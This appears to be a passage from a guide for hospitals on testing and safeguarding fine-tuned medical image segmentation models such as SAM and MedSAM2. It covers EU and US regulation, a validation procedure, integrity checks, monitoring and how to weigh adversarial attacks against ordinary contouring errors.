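Article 15 of the AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move them to a different part of the Act's annex. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the high-risk requirements, including robustness, would then no longer apply to them directly. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports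 that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee supported removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission to write rules specific to medical AI. Until lawmakers settle this, manufacturers must follow the existing device regulation, which requires state-of-the-art software development, including information security, but does not mention adversarial examples.

### When a hospital fine-tunes an open model

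A hospital that fine-tunes SAM for its own patients takes on much of a manufacturer's work. The EU Medical Device Regulation lets the hospital use the model without an outside assessment if it meets several conditions. The hospital must not pass the device to another institution, and it must run a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, and review how it performs in use. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, which is hard to do for normal organs because companies already sell software that outlines them.

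Such a model appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category because no outside body has to assess it. This is an inference from the two conditions above, so a hospital should confirm it with its regulator. The same European Parliament committee wants some flexibility for devices that hospitals develop themselves, but it also wants rules on documentation and human oversight when hospitals use high-risk devices.

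US rules are less clear. US law treats software that analyses medical images as a device, but the FDA's clearance process is better suited to companies that sell products than to hospitals that write software for their own patients. A hospital that retrains a cleared product can't rely on the original clearance, because the FDA never reviewed the new weights.

Whatever the law requires, the hospital needs a record of the parent model, its exact version, the training scans and the test results. Someone also has to follow new research on the parent model. Two universal attacks on SAM 3 appeared in September and November 2026, and a hospital that fine-tuned SAM 3 over the summer would not have tested for either.

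### A procedure for the decision

1. Write down the intended use in one sentence, including the organ, the type of scan, who gives the prompt and what happens to the mask.
2. Go through the threat table and keep the threats that fit. The useful questions are who handles the scan before the model receives it and who would gain from a wrong outline.
3. Set the acceptance limits before running any test, so that the results can't influence them.
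4. Run the baseline tests with clinicians' prompts and ordinary image problems. If the model fails these, stop.
5. Run the attack tests for the threats that remain.
6. Add safeguards and repeat the failed tests with the safeguards in place.
7. Run the model alongside current practice, without using its masks on patients.
8. Agree on what to monitor and when to withdraw the model, and name the person who can switch it off.

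The limits need more than one measure. Contour+, a contouring program that the FDA cleared in October 2024, had to reach a minimum Dice and a minimum surface Dice at 2 mm, according to Innolitics' *Contour+ (MVision AI Segmentation)*. Surface Dice is the share of the two outlines' surfaces that lie within a set distance of each other. A distance of 2 mm suits large organs, where an error of that size hardly matters. But if a tumour has a 10 mm radius and its mask is 2 mm too small all round, the mask gets a perfect surface Dice at 2 mm while missing about half the tumour's volume. For small tumours, the tester should use a smaller distance and also measure the signed volume error.

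The number of patients tested matters as much as the limit. If none of 59 patients has an unacceptable outline, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. With no failures in 20 patients, the tester can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

### Safeguards around the model

To check the integrity of a scan, software computes a hash, or checksum, when the scan leaves the scanner, stores it separately and checks it again before the model runs. This exposes any perturbation added inside the hospital's network, but it doesn't help with a scan that arrives on a disc, which may already have been altered. For those scans, the hospital can request the original directly from the hospital that made it.

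Model files need the same check every time the software starts, not only after download. A digital signature also shows who published the file. The check should cover the intensity window and other image preparation settings, because changing just one of them can hide a lesion.

A second model can catch masks that the first gets wrong. Suppose the main model gives a harmful mask in 40 of 1,000 cases, and the second disagrees with 36 of those masks and with 96 of the 960 good ones. Staff then review 132 cases, 27% of which have a harmful mask. By comparison, nearly all of an attack detector's alarms are false, because attacks are much rarer than ordinary errors.

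The second model should differ from the first in design and be derived from a different base model. nnInteractive would be a reasonable choice to use alongside MedSAM2, although frequency attacks have transferred between unrelated 3D networks. Two models trained on the same public scans may also make the same mistakes.

Mandatory review works better if, in a random sample of cases, a clinician outlines the target before seeing the model's mask. Comparing the two outlines shows how much the model's errors influence reviewers, which the number of edits doesn't measure.

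Monitoring should include a fixed set of scans that the software reruns each week and after every update. Any change in those masks points to a change in the model or its settings. The hospital can also track how often the software returns an empty mask. If it processes 200 scans a month and 2% normally give empty masks, it would expect 4 a month, and a sensible alarm level would be 10 or more. But if the true rate doubled to 4%, this alarm would go off in only about a quarter of months. The alarm would also almost certainly miss an attack on one patient.

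Withdrawing the model is easier if the clinic has planned for it. The software should log the model version, the scan's hash, the prompt, and the mask before and after editing, so that staff can find every patient whose outline came from a faulty version. Staff also need to be able to outline scans by hand, a skill they will lose if they don't practise it.

### Two cases with different answers

The limits in this table are illustrative, since no regulator has set any for promptable models.

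| | Tumour volumes for research | Tumour contours for radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Average volume within 5% of manual outlines | No part of the tumour more than 2 mm outside the reviewed outline |
| Attack test | Only if outsiders supply scans | Yes, including an attack on the prompted slice alone |
| Review | Random sample | Every patient, with an independent outline for some |
| Decision | Use it | Do not use its masks for treatment yet |

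Suppose a research group wants tumour volumes from 2,000 archived liver scans, all from the hospital's own scanners. At half an hour per scan, the low end of Qamar's estimate, manual outlining would take 1,000 hours. Drawing boxes for the model instead would take about 18 hours, assuming three lesions per scan and 11 seconds per box, the pace of the medical students in the bone study. Finding the lesions and fixing the masks would add to that, but the model would still save a lot of time.

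No treatment depends on these volumes and nobody gains from falsifying them, so the group can skip the attack tests. It can concentrate on bias, because a consistent error doesn't average out over 2,000 scans as random errors do. It could compare the model's outlines of 100 scans with outlines drawn by hand without seeing the model's. If the model's volumes came out 3% too small on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, the true bias would probably lie between 7% too small and 1% too large. That range is too wide to confirm that the bias is within a 5% limit, but outlining 400 scans would halve its width.

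The answer changes if the volumes are used to judge whether a drug has worked and clinics outside the hospital send the scans. Someone then has a motive to alter the scans and full control of their pixels. The group should run the transfer attack from the public parent model and check the follow-up scans by hand, since those are the most likely to be altered.

In radiotherapy, the department usually makes its own planning scan, so a patient cannot submit an altered one. The remaining attackers are inside the network, where they could edit the saved outline directly. The risk of an attack is therefore lower than the possible harm suggests, and the department can decide whether to use the model based on its ordinary errors alone.

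A quarter of MedSAM2's CT lesion masks had a Dice below 0.74, even with nearly perfect boxes. For a tumour with a 10 mm radius, a mask of the right size shifted 3.5 mm to one side has that score. If clinicians left 70% of this error, the reviewed outline would still be 2.5 mm off and use up half of a 5 mm margin meant to cover movement. A department can reasonably use cleared software for normal organs, with review, and run a promptable model on tumours only in the background. It might reconsider after 59 consecutive patients with no reviewed outline outside the limit.

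### Which risks deserve the effort first

The public argument for strict testing is mostly about regulation. TÜV-Verband wants medical devices to stay under the AI Act's high-risk rules, including those on robustness, and argues that these rules protect patients and are not red tape. Its members sell testing services, so they have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The Parliament committee replies that device makers should not have to meet the same requirement under two laws. Neither side specifies which adversarial tests a contouring model should pass.

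Researchers have not settled which threats to address first. *Towards Trustworthy Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Shi, Rezai and colleagues, 2024) groups prompt errors, unfamiliar data, adversarial attacks and data poisoning under robustness, without ranking them. Xia and colleagues provide the best argument for making adversarial tests a condition of use, because their attack reduced SAMed's accuracy to almost nothing using only public weights. The best argument for ordinary security comes from Mirsky and colleagues, since an intruder who can intercept unencrypted scans does not need to attack the model.

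By a rough count, ordinary failures affect more patients than attacks do. If a hospital outlines 1,000 tumours a year and 5% of the masks are unacceptable because of poor boxes or images, that is 50 patients a year. If one scan in 10,000 carries a successful attack, that is one patient in ten years. But attackers choose their targets, so the risk can vary widely between hospitals. A clinic that wants its trial patients to look better might alter every scan it sends, and an average over all hospitals would not reflect the risk from that clinic.

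On one graphics card, a white-box test on 30 patients takes a few hours for each perturbation budget, so it rarely takes resources from other safety work. Defences, however, can reduce accuracy on clean images, as Robust SAM did. It makes sense to run the attack tests early but to spend most of the repair budget on prompts, image quality and network security.

A clinic should require adversarial testing before using the model when the person who supplies the scan gains from a wrong outline and no clinician checks each mask. In other cases, this testing can come after the baseline tests. A documented attack on a clinical segmentation model would be a good reason to test earlier, but hospitals are unlikely to recognise an attack unless they keep the original scans and their hashes.
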